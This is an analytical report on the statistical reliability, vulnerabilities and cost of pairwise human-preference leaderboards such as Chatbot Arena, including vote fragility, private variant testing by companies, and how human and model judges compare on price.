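Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported much larger savings by also choosing which models to compare. They picked each pair with a sorting algorithm, like those used to alphabetize a list. For each pair they kept a running total of evidence, which works like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on one model. If that model is not better, the gambler can expect no profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researchers could therefore check the total after every vote and stop once it reached the threshold they had set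 for that pair.

On Arena's votes, this method ranked 46 models using 9.7% of them. Its ranking agreed with 61.0% of preferences, compared with 62.6% for the ranking from all the votes. Across three datasets, it used about 7% to 22% of the votes. This does not contradict Lee's proof, which concerns the choice of prompts for a single pair. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also gained only modestly from choosing prompts. Their best method needed fewer votes than random choice in 57% to 59% of trials.

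The savings also don't make close models easier to separate. The method deliberately accepts a higher risk of error on pairs that take many votes to resolve or are nearly tied, because getting a near-tie wrong barely lowers a ranking's overall agreement with the votes. This makes it reasonable for sorting 46 models, but not for finding out which of the top two is better.

Lee believes that the choice of test matters more than how an evaluator distributes votes within it. For pairs of models that appear in both Arena and MT-Bench, the median variance of win rates from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on Arena (0.102, compared with 0.066). Lee concluded that MT-Bench's curated questions produce more consistent preferences, so each vote provides more information.

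The 1.5-fold difference is probably an overestimate. Nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote, so its win rate was either 0% or 100%, and the randomness of individual votes counted as variation between prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per question, so Lee could separate out 0.015 of the variance as voting noise. Adding that noise back to MT-Bench's variance reduces the ratio to about 1.3, and some of the remaining difference may be due to MT-Bench's expert raters.

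MT-Bench, which uses curated questions, also had close pairs. Three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and separating two models at the median margin of those three, 0.037, takes about 1,900 votes. The median margin over all 15 pairs was 0.285, slightly smaller than Arena's 0.321, although the two sets contain different pairs.

### How a few votes can change the order

Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a fault that affects a fixed share of the votes. If X wins a fraction 1/2 + δ of n votes against Y, it leads by 2δn votes. Removing that many of X's wins produces a tie, so the fraction of all votes that must be removed is 2δ. For a rating gap of 7 points, this is about 2%, whether the pair has a thousand votes or a million.

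In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Dropping two of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Dropping three changed which models were in the top five.

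Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a Bradley–Terry rating in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it.

The researchers applied the same check to other rankings, including one of basketball teams.

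| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games to drop to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
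| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, and losing two votes at random would hardly ever matter. The Arena result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. In 3,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 1,500 by about 27, so a lead that depends on two votes could easily be due to chance. Confidence intervals already show when a lead is that uncertain, but they don't reveal every fragile ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found rankings in which one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals, but lost that position when they dropped a small share of the votes.

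They suggested that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also ranked only six models, and gaps between adjacent models tend to be wider when there are fewer of them.

Careless voting is a more ordinary problem. Zhao and colleagues treated about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models as correct, replaced 10% of them with random votes and tracked three models. One stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th and one fell from 36th to 41st. Random votes don't favour any model, so on average they shrink every margin by a tenth, and separating two models then takes 23% more votes. The five-place moves probably came from close ratings in that part of the table and too little data, since the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. More votes would largely solve this problem.

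More votes would not solve the problem if the bad votes all favoured the same model. When Zhao and colleagues made 10% of the votes favour one of three models, that model rose at least four places, and further voting with the same bias would have kept it there. Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes are careless or dishonest. The site screens for bots and suspicious voters and limits how many votes it accepts from one internet address per day.

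### Private testing and unequal treatment

Even when every vote is honest, a ranking can also mislead if companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A company could withdraw the weaker variants and publish only the best one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

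Choosing the highest of several scores favours variants that were lucky. Suppose a company tests 50 identical variants with 3,000 decisive votes each. The standard error of each score is about 6 points, and the highest of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winner looks about 14 points better than it is. Arena estimated the effect at around 11 points in its reply to the paper.

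Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 of them. Arena objected that this result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that any gain from luck disappears as new votes come in.

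Arena is right to separate the two effects, and its estimate of the effect of luck is close to what simple theory predicts. But even if the published model's score is perfectly accurate, a company that tried 27 variants has an advantage over one that tried a single variant, because it could pick the one Arena's visitors liked best. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained on his blog in April 2025 that Arena had ignored this incentive to test many variants in its first response, and that the public could have learned from the unpublished scores how well companies were doing. Arena later said that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025.

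To show the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, as they should for identical models. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference was unsurprising. Two different variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

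LMArena changed its rules after the dispute. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena now marks the published score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count towards the score, 2,000 new ones shrink a lucky gain of 11 points to about 7.

Different companies' models also received very different numbers of votes. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. This need not bias the scores, because Bradley–Terry ratings can allow for uneven pairing. But a model with ten times as many votes has an interval about a third as wide, so the smaller company's rank is much less certain. Arena defended showing the best models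 more often, saying it was better for visitors, and its 2025 policy gave models in the top ten three times the normal weight.

More appearances also give a company more of the prompts that visitors write. Singh and colleagues trained a Cohere model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena fairly objected that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge, so its results can't establish how people would vote. The experiment is still reason to suspect that training on Arena's prompts can raise a model's rank without making it better at other tasks.

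Old ratings can become misleading too, because the prompts change over time. English fell from more than 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to about half by January 2025. By April 2025 the site had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 models, so their ratings reflected earlier prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and gradually shifted the prompts from one kind to the other. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final order of all four changed. In June 2025 Arena began publishing a list of retired models, which helps readers identify ratings that may be out of date but does not correct them.

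## What does a human comparison cost in money and time?

A human test costs roughly the number of judgments multiplied by the price of each, plus the cost of finding and preparing raters. The number of judgments depends on how close the models are in quality, and the price of each depends mostly on how long a rater takes to decide. That time ranges from a minute or two for short answers to more than an hour for a professional report.

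Human comparison takes money and time beyond the hours raters spend judging. The evaluator has to recruit raters, explain the task and, for specialist work, confirm that they know the subject. Some judgments are used for quality control, such as pairs with an obvious winner that test whether a rater is paying attention. Others end in ties or repeat a comparison to measure agreement. Someone also has to pay for the computing that produces the answers, and the developer has to wait for the result.

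### Unpaid votes on a public site

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it gives them free use of chatbots and pays for the computing. According to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a podcast interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, the company is spending most of a $100 million investment on inference, the computing that generates the answers.

Many conversations never lead to a vote. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reported more than 700 million conversations, about 8.5 for each of the site's 82 million votes. If each conversation cost one cent to serve, each vote would cost about 8.5 cents in computing alone.

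Arena covers part of this cost by selling evaluations. In September 2025 LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a service for AI developers and other businesses. Customers receive a detailed analysis of how visitors judged a model, samples of the feedback to check the results against, and a committed delivery date. They can also test unfinished versions of a model before release, according to Sacra, which analyses private companies.

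SiliconANGLE (2026) put the service's sales at an annual rate of $30 million in January 2026, and by June Angelopoulos had announced $100 million. Both figures are recent sales projected over a year, so Arena had not necessarily earned $100 million. Customers pay according to use, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer tests. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors put in another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

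Arena's revenue cannot be converted into a price per vote, because customers also buy analysis, data and a guaranteed delivery time. The public ranking remains free, and Angelopoulos says developers cannot pay to have a model added or removed.

For developers who use the free ranking, the main burden is waiting. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on an unreleased model before it gives the developer a private result. When LMArena launched its paid service, it had more than two million votes a month. At that rate, a model that appeared in 1% of comparisons would get 1,000 votes in a day and a half. Separating it reliably from a rival 25 rating points away would take about 3,900 votes on each model, or six days, even with no tie votes. For a gap of 10 points, the wait would be more than five weeks. More votes on the site or more frequent appearances would shorten these waits, but showing one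 model more often means showing the others less.

### Paid crowd workers

Paying people removes the dependence on visitors and is cheap for simple judgments. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, researchers hired workers through the online marketplace Prolific at £9 an hour, about $12. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each, which pays for about 25 seconds of work at that rate.

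Comparing chatbot answers takes longer because a rater has to read a prompt and two answers, each of which may run to several hundred words. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) draws on earlier studies to estimate that having people evaluate 1,000 items takes days and costs roughly $1,000 or more, or at least $1 per item. This estimate covers many kinds of evaluation, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of comparing chatbot answers.

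### Experts, and the case of GDPval

Experts charge more per hour, but they can be quick. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single answer against a list of criteria took 4.73.

Forty of the lawyers came through Snorkel AI, a data company, and the researchers valued their time at $125 an hour. The other eleven volunteered through two large law firms, and the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour. A comparison that took the median time is therefore worth $4 or $32, depending on the lawyer. All the comparisons and scores took 242 hours, worth about $48,500, though the researchers spent less than that.

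Two minutes is very little time for legal work. Each lawyer saw three answers to a task and compared them in all three pairings, so by the last pair they had already read both answers. Yang and colleagues also suspected that the lawyers took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. Judgments may be cheap partly because raters are checking less.

Comparisons take far longer when experts have to examine a complete piece of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. A typical task includes reference files and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

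OpenAI graded models by giving an expert in the relevant occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The expert ranked the work and explained the ranking in detail. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

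Each comparison took more than an hour on average. An expert grading a given task for the first time took 109 minutes, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation to value those 109 minutes at $86, or about $47 an hour, which they considered too low for such experienced people.

OpenAI had each model attempt each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each, they would take about a year of one person's full-time work and cost about $93,000 at $47 an hour. Testing all seven models in the paper would cost about $650,000. OpenAI did not publish what it spent, and ranking several pieces of work at once would have saved some reading. The paper lists cost among the benchmark's limitations.

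If all 1,980 judgments were independent, the test could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points or more between two models' win rates against the human professionals. But the judgments are not fully independent, because there are nine for each task, and a model that misunderstands a task may fail it on every attempt.

The repeated grading was still necessary because experts often disagreed. Inter-rater agreement was 71%. In a separate check, OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate work by its model GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work.

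OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every verdict were a choice between two options, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the model beat chance by 16 points and the experts by 21. The model cannot grade every task in the set, and OpenAI recommends human experts as the main method.

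GDPval's official scores still came from human experts in early 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score at the time, winning or tying 74% of its comparisons with human work. OpenAI had not stated how many experts judged each piece of work in these later tests.

The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro, rather than a person, compares the models' work. This version uses only the public tasks and leaves out the human professionals' work, so its ratings measure how models compare with one another, but not how often they match a professional. Anyone reading a newer GDPval score needs to check which version it comes from and who graded it.

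### A budget for a 25-point gap

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one, and the true gap is 25 rating points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53.6%. Detecting that gap with 90% power takes about 2,000 decisive votes. If 20% of judgments are ties, raters must make 2,500 judgments, and quality checks add 10%, for a total of 2,750.

The table shows what those judgments cost for three kinds of rater. Crowd workers earn Prolific's $12 an hour, and the marketplace adds an assumed fee of one third. They spend an assumed three minutes on each pair of chat answers. Lawyers earn $125 an hour and work at about the speed Yang and colleagues recorded. The third group earns $47 an hour and spends an hour on each comparison, as in GDPval.

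| | Crowd workers, chat answers | Lawyers, quick comparisons | Professionals, full work products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cost per judgment | $0.80 | $4.17 | $47 |
| Total working time | 138 hours | 92 hours | 2,750 hours |
| Total cost | $2,200 | $11,500 | $129,000 |

These totals leave out recruitment, training and the computing needed to generate the answers. They also hold only if every judgment is independent. If 275 crowd workers each made ten judgments, a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same worker would raise the cost to about $4,200.

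The professionals are paid less per hour than the lawyers, but their test costs eleven times as much because each judgment takes so long. At $125 an hour, the professionals' test would cost $344,000. A hundred professionals each spending ten hours a week on it would need almost three weeks, while 275 crowd workers could finish in half an hour each.

The budget also assumes that every group prefers the better model by the same margin. Experts may notice mistakes that crowd workers miss, which would widen the margin and reduce the number of votes needed. To match the crowd's total cost, the quick lawyers would have to prefer the better model 58% of the time instead of 53.6%, which seems achievable if that model makes noticeably fewer legal errors. The professionals would have to prefer it about 78% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs a reason other than statistical efficiency to pay for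 hour-long comparisons, such as wanting to test the models on work that crowd workers can't judge at all.

### Why better models cost more to compare

The number of votes needed to separate two models is proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them, so it rises if progress brings competing models closer together. Under the same assumptions, separating two models 50 points apart would cost about $560 with crowd workers. For a gap of 10 points, it would cost about $14,000 with crowd workers and $820,000 with professionals who spent an hour on each comparison.

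The price of each vote can rise at the same time. Once models handle everyday requests well, a developer may want to compare them on harder work, where finding mistakes takes specialist knowledge and more reading. The two increases multiply, so moving from a 50-point gap on chat answers to a 25-point gap on full work products raises the cost from $560 to $129,000, or about 230 times. The smaller gap accounts for a factor of four, and the costlier judgments account for the rest.

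Harder tasks do not always take much longer to judge, though. Brand and Burnham also describe the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as product animations and apartment designs. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, but the benchmark's designers chose projects that a person can assess by looking or listening. Ordinary users can still judge ordinary requests at the old price per vote, so the cost per vote rises because developers want to measure more demanding work, not simply because the models have improved.

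### Model judges and the pace of development

A model judge is much cheaper than human judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the usual price at $10 to $50 per 1,000 items, so the 2,500 judgments in the example would cost between $25 and $125. The difference can be larger for very short texts. In the TikTok study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28. The same job would have cost about $2,160 at the rate the researchers paid their human workers.

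Model judges are also faster. Arena reports that the model it trained on human votes can rank a new chatbot in under an hour instead of days.

Speed matters because developers make many versions of a model before they release one. Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before Llama 4, nearly one a day. Comparing that many variants with an existing model, and detecting a 25-point gap each time, would cost a total of about $59,000 with crowd workers, about $3.5 million with professionals judging full work products, and about $700 to $3,400 with a model judge. Each professional test would take three weeks, so most results would arrive too late to affect the next version. A model judge could provide results for each variant the same day.

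Human judgments remain part of the cost, because a developer still has to check the model judge against them. Arena suggests using its automatic scores to pick the most promising models from a large group before a full test with people. If a developer did this with 27 variants and sent only the best three to crowd workers, the total would fall from $59,000 to between $7,000 and $10,000. However, the model judge might discard the variant that people would have liked best.

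## Have the best models moved closer together in people's votes?

In general chat, the best models are much closer together in people's votes than they were in 2023. Then, raters preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about three times in four. Today, when the best models of two leading developers are compared, the stronger one wins only slightly more than half of the decisive votes. But the gap did not keep shrinking during 2026, and people still see clear differences between some of these models when they compare working websites instead of written answers.

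### The gap between developers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, tracks each developer's best model on Arena's general text ranking. In early 2023, OpenAI had 1,322 points and Google had 1,117. In the previous year's edition, the top four spanned about 97 points. In March 2026, Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) spanned only 22.

By November the gap had widened a little. On Arena's page for 22 November 2026, which covers 9.2 million votes and 427 models, Google leads with 1,527 points, followed by Meta with 1,512 and Anthropic with 1,507. These three developers hold all of the top 15 places, so the best model from any other developer has at most 1,493 points. It has at least 1,488, the score of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. That score is from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on the Chinese technology news site IT之家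 that reports Arena's rankings with their margins of error.

| Date | Models compared | Rating gap | Win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's best and Google's best | 205 | 76.5% |
| Previous year's survey | First and fourth | About 97 | 63.6% |
| March 2026 | First and fourth developer | 22 | 53.2% |
| November 2026 | First and fourth developer | 34 to 39 | 54.9% to 55.6% |

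The 2023 figure may exaggerate the trend because it compares the leader with one rival that was far behind. The fall from 97 points to 22 does not have this problem. The small rise since March may be partly chance, because the score of Google's leading model has a margin of error of 10 points either way.

Other gaps have also widened again after nearly closing. In May 2023 the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was 174 points behind the best closed model. The gap was 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. The best Chinese model was 5 points behind the best American one in February 2025, and 39 points behind in both March and November 2026. Meta's best model moved closer to the leader between March and November 2026, from 168 points behind to 15.

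Stanford HAI also expresses these gaps as percentages, such as a 2.7% American lead over China in March. Those percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the American lead would still be 39 points, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model 55.6% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was first in March with 1,503 points and had the same score eight months later, in November, when it was seventh. This suggests that the scale had barely moved and that November's leader was about 24 points better than March's. At that distance, people would still choose March's leader over November's in 46.6% of decisive votes.

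The prompts changed somewhat between March and November. Since May, Arena has counted votes from converted one-model chats, which involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. The two rankings therefore measure slightly different things, even if Opus 4.6 had the same score on both.

### Why the top ten look so crowded

The top ten models on the November text ranking score between 1,501 and 1,527, a range of 26 points. The first would beat the tenth in about 53.7% of decisive votes, a difference that takes roughly 1,900 votes to detect. The order within the top ten is also uncertain. IT之家's edition for 23 to 29 November lists the same ten scores as Arena's page, with their margins of error. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, those margins mean that the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, could be anywhere from first to fourth.

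But these ten models come from only three developers. Six are versions of Anthropic's Claude, all scoring between 1,501 and 1,507. Three are versions of Google's Gemini 4, and the last is Meta's Muse Wonder. The close scores in the lower half of the top ten therefore show mainly that voters have no strong preference among Anthropic's models. If each developer could enter only one model, the gap between first and fourth place would grow from 15 points to at least 34.

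Some versions are the same model with a different setting for how much it reasons before answering. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each appear twice in the top 15, and in both cases the version labeled "High" scores 7 points more than the one without that label.

Developers also release new models often. Arena's log for September 2026 records 13 additions to the text ranking, from seven developers. By late November, the ranking included three versions of Anthropic's Fable: Fable 5 (added in June, scoring 1,504), Fable 5.1 (September, 1,502) and Fable 5.2 (November, 1,502). A developer that replaces its models every few months and leaves the old ones in the ranking will fill neighbouring places unless each version is clearly more popular than the last.

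Adding models to a ranking can bring the top scores closer together even if the models are unrelated. Suppose model strengths follow a bell curve. With 41 models, the expected distance between first and tenth place is about 1.4 standard deviations. With 427 models from the same bell curve, it is just under one standard deviation, about a third less. The top ten are the best 2% of the larger group, compared with the best quarter of the smaller one.

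New models can also widen the range of scores among the top models. IT之家 reported that the top ten on the text ranking were within about 15 points in the first week of September. By 15 November, after Google and Meta had added stronger models, it reported a span of 29 points. A single week's top ten is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The gaps between developers' best models are better evidence because they do not depend on how many versions each company enters.

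Those gaps may have narrowed partly because companies adapted their models to Arena. Stanford HAI repeats the concern that such adaptation partly explains high rankings there. If several companies train on the same kind of prompts and aim to please the same voters, their models could become more alike on Arena than they are elsewhere.

### What raters told Meta about their preferences

A rating gap is an indirect sign of how hard it has become to choose between two answers. Meta collected more direct evidence while training Llama 2, the chatbot it released in 2023. Its paid raters wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and picked one. They then described their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

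Meta gathered these comparisons, about 1.4 million in total, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. Meta regularly switched to better models to write the answers. Over time, the share of comparisons in which raters found one answer only negligibly better or were unsure rose sharply, while the share in which they found one significantly better fell. Meta's explanation was that raters found it hard to choose between two equally good answers.

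Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models, which predict the answer a rater will choose. One predicted choices about helpfulness and the other about safety. The table shows how often each was right on comparisons that Meta had held back from training.

| How the rater described the choice | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
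| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

When raters said they hardly had a preference, the reward models predicted their choices barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, as expected if many of those choices were close to random. Human raters also agreed with one another more often when the two answers were clearly different. As weak preferences became more common, the average comparison therefore provided less information about which answer was better.

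This is good evidence that choosing between two answers became harder as one developer refined its own model, but it is not direct evidence about rival companies, since both answers came from versions of Llama 2. As the work went on, Meta also hired more raters and asked them to write harder prompts, and the average answer grew from about 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Harder prompts should give a better model more chance to stand out, but longer answers take more effort to compare. Meta's figures do not show how much each change mattered.

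Meta adjusted its method for Llama 3, released in 2024. It collected preferences in six rounds, making the prompts more complex as the model improved and concentrating on areas where the model was still weak. Raters again used a four-step scale to show how strongly they preferred an answer. For training, Meta kept only the pairs in which the chosen answer was "better" or "significantly better", and discarded those whose answers were similar in quality.

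Meta also encouraged raters to improve the answer they had chosen, by editing it or telling the model what to change. This gave some prompts a third answer, which it ranked above the other two. Raters could therefore create a larger difference than the one between the two model answers.

Discarding similar pairs would change the result of an evaluation, though it makes sense in training, where the aim is to give the model clear examples. Suppose X's answer is clearly better on 12% of prompts and Y's on 8%, while raters split evenly on the other 80%. X wins 52% of all votes. If the evaluator discarded the votes on that 80%, X would win 60% of the rest and look much further ahead than it is in ordinary use.

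People now rank the models in these two cases far below the best. On Arena's text ranking in November 2026, the largest Llama 2 chatbot was 378th of 427 models and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was 316th. Raters were already struggling to choose between versions of these models, so the difficulty predates today's frontier models.

Arena had a related problem in 2026 with a measure that did not use pairwise votes. Its ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, includes a score for how well a model responds to correction. The score originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so the newest models got no credit for needing correction less often. In September Arena changed the score to also count getting something right the first time.

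### Where people still see clear differences

People still separate the best models more easily in Arena's ranking for front-end web development, the part of a website that users see and interact with. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, visitors ask for a website and vote on which of two anonymous models built the better one. The site runs the code, so voters can judge the result without knowing how to program. Willison's *WebDev Arena* notes that the original version showed the two working pages side by side and covered a narrow set of web programming tools.

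In the week of 16 to 22 November, the top ten on this ranking spanned 81 points, compared with 26 on the text ranking. An 81-point gap corresponds to a 61.4% win rate for the first-place model over the tenth. The table compares first and tenth place on several dates. The software row uses only the text ranking's votes on software and IT services, which Arena also publishes as a separate ranking.

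| Ranking | Date in 2026 | First | Tenth | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 6 September | 1,507 | About 1,492 | About 15 |
| General text | 15 November | 1,526 | 1,497 | 29 |
| General text | 22 November | 1,527 | 1,501 | 26 |
| Text, software only | 22 November | 1,549 | 1,531 | 18 |
| Front-end | 12 February | 1,567 | 1,442 | 125 |
| Front-end | 15 November | 1,838 | 1,704 | 134 |
| Front-end | 22 November | 1,824 | 1,743 | 81 |
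| Front-end | 29 November | 1,822 | 1,745 | 77 |

The front-end votes also separated more of the top ten models from one another, even though there were fewer votes. In the week to 22 November, 19 of the 45 pairs had intervals that did not overlap on the front-end ranking, compared with 12 on the text ranking. The ten front-end models had about 40,000 votes between them, compared with about 293,000 for the ten text models.

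But most of this advantage comes from two models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at least 47 points ahead of everything else, and they account for 16 of the 19 separated pairs. The other eight models spanned only 29 points. With margins of error as wide as theirs, eight equally good models would typically span about 18 points by chance. So voters could clearly tell the best two website builders from the rest, but had much more trouble telling the other eight apart. Arena's front-end ranking looked similar in February, when two Anthropic models led the third-place model by 57 points.

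The front-end span can also change quickly without any model getting better or worse. It fell from 134 points to 81 in one week in November. Four newly ranked models entered the top ten, which raised the tenth-place score from 1,704 to 1,743. The rest of the drop came from Fable 5.2, which lost 14 points as its votes increased from 1,215 to 2,042. That loss was within the earlier score's margin of 21 points either way.

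The top score has risen much more on the front-end ranking than on the text ranking. At the start of August the leader had 1,509 points on the text ranking and 1,705 on the front-end ranking, according to IT之家. By 22 November the top text score was 18 points higher and the top front-end score 119 points higher. Of two models that were on the front-end ranking throughout, Kimi K3 lost 17 points and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gained 2, so a general rise in scores does not explain the 119-point gain. The new front-end leader would beat a model with August's top score about two times in three.

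### Why the scores are hard to compare

Arena scores are comparable only within the same ranking, where the gap between two models reflects how often people prefer one to the other. Arena rates models separately on each ranking, against different opponents and on different requests. Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,527 points for general text, 1,549 for software questions and 1,769 for websites, but its higher website score does not mean that it is better at building websites than at conversation.

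A 50-point gap on either ranking means a win rate of about 57% among the people who vote there, on the requests they make. Equal gaps on the two rankings do not necessarily mean equal differences in ability. If one group of voters is less careful, or asks for things that every model does well, the gaps on its ranking will be smaller.

Ties can have the same effect. Suppose X wins 60% of decisive votes on two rankings that both count ties as half-wins. X leads by 70 points on the ranking with no ties, but by only 49 on the one where 30% of votes are ties. The gaps differ even though people who have a preference choose X equally often on both.

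Part of the difference between 81 points and 26 may also come from the number of models, because a smaller ranking tends to have a more spread-out top ten. Arena's front-end ranking had 41 models in February and 90 by June, still far fewer than the 427 on the text ranking.

Comparing the same two models across rankings avoids some of these problems. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both had 1,502 points on the text ranking of 22 November. On the front-end ranking a week earlier, IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 as 96 points ahead. Its score later fell, which reduces the gap to about 82 points, but that still means voters would prefer its websites 61.6% of the time. The two models had different reasoning settings on the front-end ranking, which may explain some of the gap. But the number of models or a difference in scale seems unlikely to turn a tie into a lead of that size.

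The subject of the requests does not seem to be the main reason for the wider gaps either. On the text ranking's software questions, the top ten models were within 18 points of each other, closer than on general text. People who read answers about software separated the models less than people who tried out finished websites. Building a website is also a bigger task than answering a software question, so the wider gaps could come from the harder work, from voters being able to see the result, or from both.

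## Are the models alike, or can raters not see the difference?

A win rate near one half can mean that two models are equally good, or that one is better in ways raters have trouble seeing. Collecting more votes is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the narrow gaps on Arena's text ranking do not prove that the leading models have become alike. Votes on models that never change are more informative. Arena's visitors became much harder to please during 2024, but they picked the stronger of two unchanged models as often in August as in January. This evidence predates all of today's leading models.

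### What a win rate measures

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone studied how people compare things that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Someone who looks at the same page twice may think slightly better of it the second time, so Thurstone described each specimen by its average perceived quality, q, and the noise in perception, σ, which is the spread of people's impressions around that average. A rater who compares X with Y prefers whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

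If the impressions follow a bell curve, the win rate is

P(X beats Y) = Φ( (q(X) − q(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)² − 2rσ(X)σ(Y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is one half. The term r is the correlation between the two impressions. If a rater in a generous mood thinks better of both answers, for example, r is positive and part of the noise cancels out. In the simplest case, r is zero and both answers have the same noise σ, so the denominator is σ√2.

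The win rate therefore depends on the quality difference divided by the noise. The table gives the rating gap and the number of decisive votes needed for 90% power in each of three cases.

| Quality difference | Noise per answer | Win rate | Rating gap | Decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 200 | 39 |
| 1 | 4 | 57% | 49 | 530 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 57% | 49 | 530 |

Votes alone cannot distinguish the last two rows. In one, the models differ as much as in the top row, but raters perceive the answers with four times the noise. In the other, the noise is the same as in the top row, but the difference between the models is a quarter as large. A million votes would measure the 57% very precisely but would not show which case was true.

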